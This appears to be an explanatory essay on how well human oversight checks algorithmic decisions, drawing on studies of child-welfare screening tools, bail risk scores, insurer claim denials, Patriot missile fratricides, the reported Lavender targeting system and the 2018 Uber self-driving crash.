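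It later emerged that a technical fault had made database queries wrongly return zeros for some facts about families, so some of the scores screeners saw were wrong. This created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. It used 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

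Screeners paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. After it was introduced, they sent investigators 71 percent of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 percent. When the tool displayed a score from 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of families whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the extra visits seem to have been worthwhile.

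Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 66 percent of all the families labelled mandatory, and to 57 percent of those that shouldn't have had the label. Lower on the scale, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

This is some of the best evidence that professionals can resist a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they noticed any. A screener who ignored the score and listened carefully to the caller would also have picked out many families with serious problems, and those families tend to have high correct scores. The screeners apparently never discovered the fault, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. Even a correct score was only a prediction, so a family wrongly labelled mandatory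 may still have needed a visit.

The screeners' own sources of information seem to have protected the children. Screeners had the call, which the tool didn't use, and they could look up the records it had misread. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who never practise by hand.

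### Overrides and racial gaps

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's screeners made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the tool would have produced alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and two days later Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues published new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the share of children whose families screeners chose for investigation. For the tool alone, it shows the share whose families the county would have investigated if it had followed every high-risk rating.

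| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The screeners' overrides reduced the gap by 10.8 points compared with what the tool alone would have produced. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and the gap was almost the same after the county introduced the tool as before. So the screeners mainly prevented a new disparity rather than removing an old one.

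The comparison is also slightly biased against the tool, because the hypothetical rule would have investigated 58 percent of all children, more than the screeners did. A stricter rule that investigated only children with the mandatory label would have covered 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still wider than the screeners' gap, so their overrides probably did narrow the disparity.

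A narrower gap isn't necessarily better for children. Investigating fewer Black families spares some of them a frightening visit if callers report them too readily, but it leaves some children in danger if more Black children are at risk. The accuracy figures don't show which is true. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners, but in the corrected one it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. Both analyses measured the screeners' accuracy by how well they matched outcomes the tool was built to predict, but the screeners weren't quite trying to predict those outcomes.

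### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Workers were free to ignore the score, but they recorded looking at it in at least 73 percent of those cases.

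The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool had access to. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse and neglect into an index of harm. Children whose teams had the tool scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on the index and had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. The share of children with extremely high harm scores fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 percent. Teams didn't investigate more families than before, so they must have chosen better which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, and 6 percent when teams didn't.

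These results are encouraging but tentative. Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how they would combine them. The combined result was only just statistically significant, and none of the six results was significant on its own. The trial included only 170 Black children, too few to conclude much about race.

Surprisingly, teams with the tool didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children than teams without it. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's past, so they could think about what had changed. Workers with the tool more often used words such as "new" and "prior" in their notes. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. The agency had also deliberately kept the current allegation out of the tool, so workers knew they could add information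 it lacked.

However, the trial randomised only access to the tool. It shows that the tool improved the teams' decisions, but it didn't test whether teams using the tool decide better than the tool alone. To address that question, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the tool, yet the teams still did slightly better under realistic guesses about how much an investigation helps. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is too strong.

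### Bail hearings in Dane County

Judges also receive risk scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner may reject.

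PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in bail for a man with three pending cases. The official called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favoured release. An assessment that affects only close calls can change some decisions without improving many of them.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave commissioners the assessment in a random half of hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the assessment changed decisions modestly. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, commissioners released 45 percent without bail when they saw the assessment and 58 percent when they didn't. But 28 percent of people in the assessment group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, and the assessment made no significant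 difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. Checking a decision can't achieve much if the decision hardly affects the outcome. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses data from a Utah trial of the same assessment, proposes judging such decisions by what would otherwise have happened, instead of by risk alone. The Colorado teams may have done something similar when they passed over high-scoring families whom investigators had recently visited.

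According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Dane County began providing the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody in January 2020. It did so before these results were available, four years ahead of the final report. Green's proposal would have required the evidence before the county expanded its use of the assessment.

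### Outcomes nobody sees

If a judge sets bail for a man the algorithm would have released, and the man can't pay, he stays in jail. Nobody then learns whether he would have committed a crime if freed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the human's decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Likewise, if a doctor blocks a dose of morphine, nobody learns whether it would have harmed the patient.

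Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) partly avoided the problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using 1,891 early cases from the Dane County trial. The numbers in this table are invented to show how their method works.

| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and committed a crime | 180 | 170 |
| Released and didn't | 520 | 510 |
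| Given cash bail | 300 | 320 |

The researchers assigned cases at random, so about the same number of people in each group would have committed a crime if released. With the score, 10 fewer of them went free, which means that the judge correctly set bail for 10 more. But 10 fewer harmless people went free as well, so the judge also set bail needlessly for 10 more people. The two changes cancel out:

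Change in mistakes = −10 + 10 = 0

This calculation doesn't require knowing what anyone given bail would have done. The actual result was much the same, with no significant change in the judge's mistakes.

It is harder to work out how the score would have done without the judge, because no group of defendants had their bail set by the score alone. In the cases where the judge hadn't seen the score, the judge required cash bail for 25.2 percent of people, while the score would have required it for 36.5 percent. The records show how people behaved when the judge released them despite the score recommending bail. They can't show how people would have behaved if the score had released them but the judge set bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to allow for every possibility and could give only a range for the score's results.

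That range was narrow enough to show that the score alone would have led to more needless bail. But for missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't come back. How the two harms compare is a moral judgment that a trial can't settle. The early data also come from a single judge, and beating the scores is less impressive because Griffin and colleagues found that they predicted poorly.

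The hospital's records would be even less informative, because a doctor who checks a robot mostly stops things from happening. Child-welfare screeners have the reverse problem, because they learn what investigators find when they visit a home but hear about the other families only if something else goes wrong. Grimon and Mills could assess the screeners' decisions only because they had hospital records for children nobody had visited.

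### Judges who want something else

Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for serious crimes, partly to send fewer people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they had other aims.

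A judge might, for example, treat youth as a reason for mercy, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Overriding the algorithm for this reason is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but it may be right if a sentence should also reflect how much blame someone deserves.

Some overrides are harder to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. This added to the racial gap in who stayed in jail, whereas the freedom to override limited a gap in Allegheny County.

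Judges also differ greatly in skill. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. These results are much less favourable to human checking than those of the Allegheny study, and they suggest that a hospital should measure each doctor's performance as well as the average. In *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review of the wider research, Dyevre concludes that such algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

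### Denials in batches at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked whether Cigna covered the treatment on a claim for the diagnosis given. If it didn't, a doctor could sign the refusal in a batch with dozens of others, without opening the patients' files.

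Doctors need 100 hours to issue 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, but would need 25,000 hours at five minutes each, so Cigna had a financial reason to prefer the faster method. The average time doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' policies. A doctor may have little to add when two codes plainly don't match, but in that case the doctor's signature isn't a check on the software.

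Cigna disputes this account. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company called a lawsuit over the practice "baseless" and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Cigna has also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That answers part of the criticism, but patients may still have to pay for the treatment themselves.

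Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that state law required it to examine each insurance claim individually. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. He allowed the patients to rewrite those claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that he accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx refusals.

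One of the remaining plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two patients and a possible class action. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked for more time. After three years, the patients still have no final ruling.

Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, whatever the software recommends. But Cigna's doctors were licensed too, so such a rule protects patients only if the reviewer takes time to read the file.

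### When the human check was worth having

The table compares the conditions under which these people worked.

| | Child-welfare workers | Dane County commissioners | Cigna's doctors, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Often several minutes in Colorado, with about a quarter of discussions lasting 15 or more | A short court hearing | About 1.2 seconds |
| Information the machine lacked | The current allegation | Lawyers' arguments and details of the alleged crime | The patient's file, if the doctor opened it |
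| Power to override | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for Allegheny's highest scores | Yes | Yes on paper, but using it would have slowed the work |
| Feedback on errors | What investigators found, but only for families they visited | New arrests and missed court dates, but only for people released | Appeals, which few patients file |

The caseworkers, judges and doctors all had the formal power to disagree with the algorithm, so that power alone can't explain why their oversight seems to have worked better in some places than others. Allegheny's screeners used it freely, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Cigna's doctors reportedly used it much less, probably because they had no time to find a reason to disagree.

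Having time isn't enough either, since the commissioners held a hearing with lawyers on both sides and the assessment still made no difference to outcomes. Results were more promising in child welfare, where workers heard information the machine lacked and had time to consider it. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the better results, but the explanation fits what Angelova and colleagues found about the better judges.

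A doctor who sees only the robot nurse's own data resembles the Cigna doctor more than the Allegheny screener. The hospital might do better if a human nurse who can see the patient had the power to stop a dose.

People in all these jobs got poor feedback because they mostly saw the results of only one kind of decision. Similarly, a doctor who blocks doses would hear about patients left in pain but not about the overdoses she prevented.

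The hospital could fill part of this gap with a trial. It could let the robot give doses without a doctor's approval to a randomly chosen half of the patients who agreed to take part, but only within a range that doctors already consider safe. Comparing pain and breathing in the two groups would show what the doctor's approval adds for routine doses. Testing dangerous doses this way would be unethical, so the hospital would still have to rely on simulated requests for those.

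## Human control of weapons and self-driving cars

A doctor overseeing a robot nurse could spend five minutes on a difficult request if her hospital allowed it. Soldiers who believe a missile is coming at them may have one minute to decide what to do, and the safety driver in a self-driving test car may have a second or two. Official inquiries have reconstructed several such cases, including what the machine displayed and how long people had to act.

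### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, learned that engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where it is harder to tell what an object is and whose it is.

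In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot missile crew saw the radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members instantly.

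The crew didn't know the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The airmen didn't know either, because some power failures didn't trigger a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted set of IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

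People far from the battery had made some of the most important choices in advance. They had programmed its computer to identify anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

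US investigators found no negligence by the crew, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that nobody had been charged or disciplined. That seems fair, because the crew had followed their rules. They had the power to refuse, but almost everything they could see in that minute suggested they should fire.

Hawley reports that commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that somebody could double-check before anything fired, but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to be prepared, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor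 hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The added check had depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, that one routine order would now allow the computer to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The military's public summary was harsher, finding that the soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

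### Rare mistakes and rarer missiles

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The two shootings look very different depending on what they are compared with:

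Share of friendly flights shot down by Patriot = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005 percent

Share of Patriot engagements that hit a friendly aircraft = 2 / 11 ≈ 18 percent

A system can therefore leave almost all friendly aircraft alone and still be wrong nearly one time in five when it fires. An operator who knows only that the system rarely makes mistakes will trust it too much when it proposes to shoot.

The formula for when checking is worthwhile shows what a crew would have needed to achieve. Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an enemy missile through are equally bad. With nine justified shots for every two mistaken ones, a crew that wrongly blocks 10 percent of the justified shots does more good than harm only if it stops more than 45 percent of the mistaken ones:

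2 × 45 percent = 9 × 10 percent

A crew with a good picture of the airspace might manage that. If the enemy missiles might carry chemical warheads, as commanders feared in 2003, letting one through would be worse, and the crew would have to catch a larger share of the mistakes.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley doubts that more control helps much by itself. He quotes the general who asked for his help after the shootings as describing the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Military rules already required "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience this often meant little more than someone sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

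More human control can also make a weapon too slow to stop an attack. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks this removed Patriot from the fighting. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Hawley still supports automatic fire against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

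The Army later taught Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications. But similar mistakes occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

### When people were wrong and the machine was right

Human judgment caused a much worse disaster in 1988. The US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry later examined the system's recordings, which show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

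But one sailor reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The crew radioed several warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Fogarty's inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to misread their instruments. The displays added to the difficulty, because the large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, and someone had to compare successive readings on a small screen to see whether it was climbing. The inquiry recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the defence secretary rejected the recommendation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

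This case supports Malle's point that fear can bias people but not machines. An automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner, though. A program set to hold fire on climbing aircraft with a civilian code would not have fired, but one set to attack any aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas without answering warnings would have fired sooner than the captain did.

Sailors made a similar mistake more recently, on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one of them. Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought people at several levels could have prevented it. According to a Navy statement quoted by Janes, the causes were too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that crew members didn't challenge the decision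 strongly enough. A captain who acts as the human check on a machine therefore also needs people who will challenge the captain's own decisions.

We can't learn from every such incident whether humans or machines judge better. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. The US military's first statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), confirmed the shootings but left the cause to an investigation. Nobody can tell whether automation contributed without knowing what the operators saw and how the system was set.

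### Lavender and the 20-second check

In the most disputed case, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) described software that the Israeli military used to find people to bomb in Gaza. The investigation, published in April with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used such software in the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) denied many of their claims and maintained its denial when it updated its statement in October 2026, and no official inquiry has settled what happened.

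| | Intelligence officers, as reported | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
| How people check it | For junior targets, about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person is male | An analyst investigates independently, and an authorised officer approves the target |
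| How many civilian deaths are acceptable | Limits set in advance by the target's rank, such as 15 or 20 for a junior militant | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The two sides agree that Lavender exists, that analysts used it, and that a person formally decided on each strike. +972 Magazine itself has said that these were not fully autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

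According to the officers, the military began relying on Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its selections and found that 90 percent were correctly linked to Hamas. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

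The reported check could catch very few of the mistakes. It removed women, on the assumption that the armed groups had none in their ranks. But the officers described mistakes involving men who shared a militant's name, police and civil defence workers, and a son or brother who had been given a militant's phone. A man in any of these groups would pass the check, so the share of bad proposals stopped, as used in the formula for checking, was close to zero for men, however conscientious the officer was.

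The officers also said that on days when they ran short of targets, they lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a strict cut-off produces 20,000 names, of which 5 percent are wrong, and a looser one adds 17,000 more, of which 16 percent are wrong:

Mistakes = 0.05 × 20,000 + 0.16 × 17,000 = 1,000 + 2,720 = 3,720

The whole list is still about 90 percent accurate, but nearly one in six of the people added by the lower cut-off is there by mistake. Accuracy measured at one cut-off is a poor guide to the accuracy of the names a lower one adds.

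The military replied largely by citing its rules, which require an independent examination of each target and forbid analysts to rely on Lavender alone. Even if those rules exist, officers could have ignored them, or commanders could have approved shortcuts for a few weeks. But a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) also denies that the military uses AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, in which an Israeli commander described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He was discussing fighting in 2021, so he may have been describing a different tool.

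*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully verify the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, urged more caution, telling The National (2024) that humans set the rules of engagement, so if things were going wrong, the cause was the rules, not malfunctioning machines.

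Omand's remark would hold even if everything the officers said were true. One of them defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's hope for military robots. But another officer, quoted in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), said the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge". Software can carry out a vengeful policy without feeling anger, and can do so faster than angry people could.

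The analysts were also rushed for a different reason than the Patriot crew. According to the officers, superiors kept demanding more targets. Spending an hour on a suspected junior militant who was at home would not have put anyone's life in immediate danger.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report.

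| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classed her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised the danger but delayed its response for a second | Was about to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car | Was looking at the road |
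| 0.02 | Gave up control | Took hold of the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movements and so failed to predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that second. Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

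The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Its managers could have watched recordings of their drivers but rarely did.

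Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez therefore ended up in much the same position that Elish described, though unlike the Patriot crews, she had clearly neglected her job. That job was the kind of monitoring that Fitts and colleagues had warned about, and Uber had removed the second employee, who might have noticed that she wasn't watching the road.

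### Cars that ask for help

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has said that its cars send a question and live video to a remote worker when they encounter something confusing, such as an unusual road closure. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around. The worker doesn't steer, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. In February 2026, a Waymo executive told a US Senate committee that some of these workers are in the Philippines.

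Uber relied on its safety driver to handle emergencies, in which she had a second or two to act. Waymo's cars handle emergencies alone and refer confusing but less urgent situations to remote staff. This suits people better, because nobody has to stay alert for hours in case of sudden danger, and the worker starts with a specific question. Like other forms of deferral, though, it fails when the software misinterprets a situation with high confidence, because the car then doesn't request help.

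The arrangement works only if the car can stop safely while it waits. Stopping is a reasonable default on a quiet street, much as holding fire is for Arkin's robot, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and some cars stood still in junctions until the company suspended its service. Staffing that is adequate on ordinary nights may be insufficient when every car needs help at the same time.

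A car's default response can also be wrong. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. There was no safety driver to blame. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators thought the company had withheld information about the dragging, and Cruise's chief executive resigned the next month.

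### Deciding before the moment comes

When a machine acts faster than a person can deliberate, whoever set its rules, thresholds and conditions of use makes most of the moral decision, and the person at the controls makes only a small part of it.

| System | Choices people made beforehand | Time left at the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | What counts as a hostile missile, and where to use automatic mode | About a minute |
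| Lavender, as reported | The score that marks someone, and how many civilians may die | About 20 seconds |
| Uber's test car | How long to delay braking, and how many staff to put in the car | A fraction of a second after the alert |
| Waymo's taxis | When to ask for help, and where to drive | As long as the car can safely wait |

Many of these look like technical settings. An engineer who adds a one-second delay may think mainly about passengers thrown forward by needless braking, but she is also deciding how much danger to people on the road to accept for a smoother ride. But unlike the driver, she has months to think about it and can consult other people.

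A drawback of moving the choice earlier is that the people who set the rules can't see the particular case. The Patriot programmers didn't know that a Tornado with a faulty transponder would come down towards a battery with poor communications. But the general risk was foreseeable. In 1992 Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted in his old paper everything that went wrong with Patriot in the war. On Kiener's view of responsibility, the people who ignored such warnings were more responsible than the crew, who had one minute to decide.

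Some rules can also give people more time. If a car's software keeps reclassifying an object, the car could slow down at once instead of waiting for a final classification. An army could reserve automatic fire for areas without friendly aircraft and require a second source of information everywhere else. Neither remedy would help against a missile that is seconds away. But if the officers' account of Lavender is right, analysts spent 20 seconds on each name because commanders wanted more targets, and the commanders could have given them longer.

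## Surveys of what people want machines to decide

The engineers and commanders who set a machine's rules rarely ask the people it will affect what they think of those rules. Psychologists have surveyed the public, usually by describing a decision, saying whether a human or a machine makes it, and asking people to rate how acceptable that is.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) recruited Americans and Canadians online, about 240 for most experiments. Each participant read about either a human or a machine and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it "should be forbidden from making these decisions". The table shows average ratings, where higher numbers mean more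 acceptable.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human in every case, even when the machine's decision turned out well. In a larger drone experiment with 485 people, who made the decision affected ratings more than the outcome did. Ratings were 1.63 points lower for a computer than for an officer, but only 0.71 points lower when the missile killed four children than when it killed a terrorist and slightly injured some bystanders.

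Some of these comparisons were unfair to the machine. In the parole experiment, the humans were a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, while the machine was a supercomputer that government agencies used for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". Many people might also have objected to a single official with no parole training making the decision. Participants rated the surgeon whose patient died below the middle of the scale, so they weren't very happy with human decision-makers either. In the story, nobody could reach the child's parents, and some participants may have thought the parents should decide. Bigman and Gray also didn't include decisions without a moral side, so they can't tell whether people object to machines making moral decisions in particular or important decisions in general.

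They think the aversion arises partly because people see machines as lacking a mind. Participants rated the machines as somewhat able to think but almost unable to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. In a separate experiment, people found an officer about half a point less acceptable if the story described him as less able to think or to feel.

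When Bigman and Gray gave the surgical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own feelings, people rated it as slightly more able to feel but not significantly more acceptable. This result doesn't support making a hospital's robot nurse sound emotional. Malle and Scheutz predicted in 2015 that few people would insist on real empathy if a robot reliably chose actions that reduced others' pain. But Malle also thought a robot that talked about serious wrongdoing in a cold voice could upset people.

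### Advice and a better record

Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Only 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with a recommendation from the computer, which is roughly what the hospital is planning.

A better success rate also made people more accepting of the computer, but only when they could compare it directly with the doctor's. When both succeeded 75 percent of the time, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 percent of the time and the doctor still 75 percent, 72 percent chose the computer and 28 percent preferred the doctor, whose decisions went wrong five times as often.

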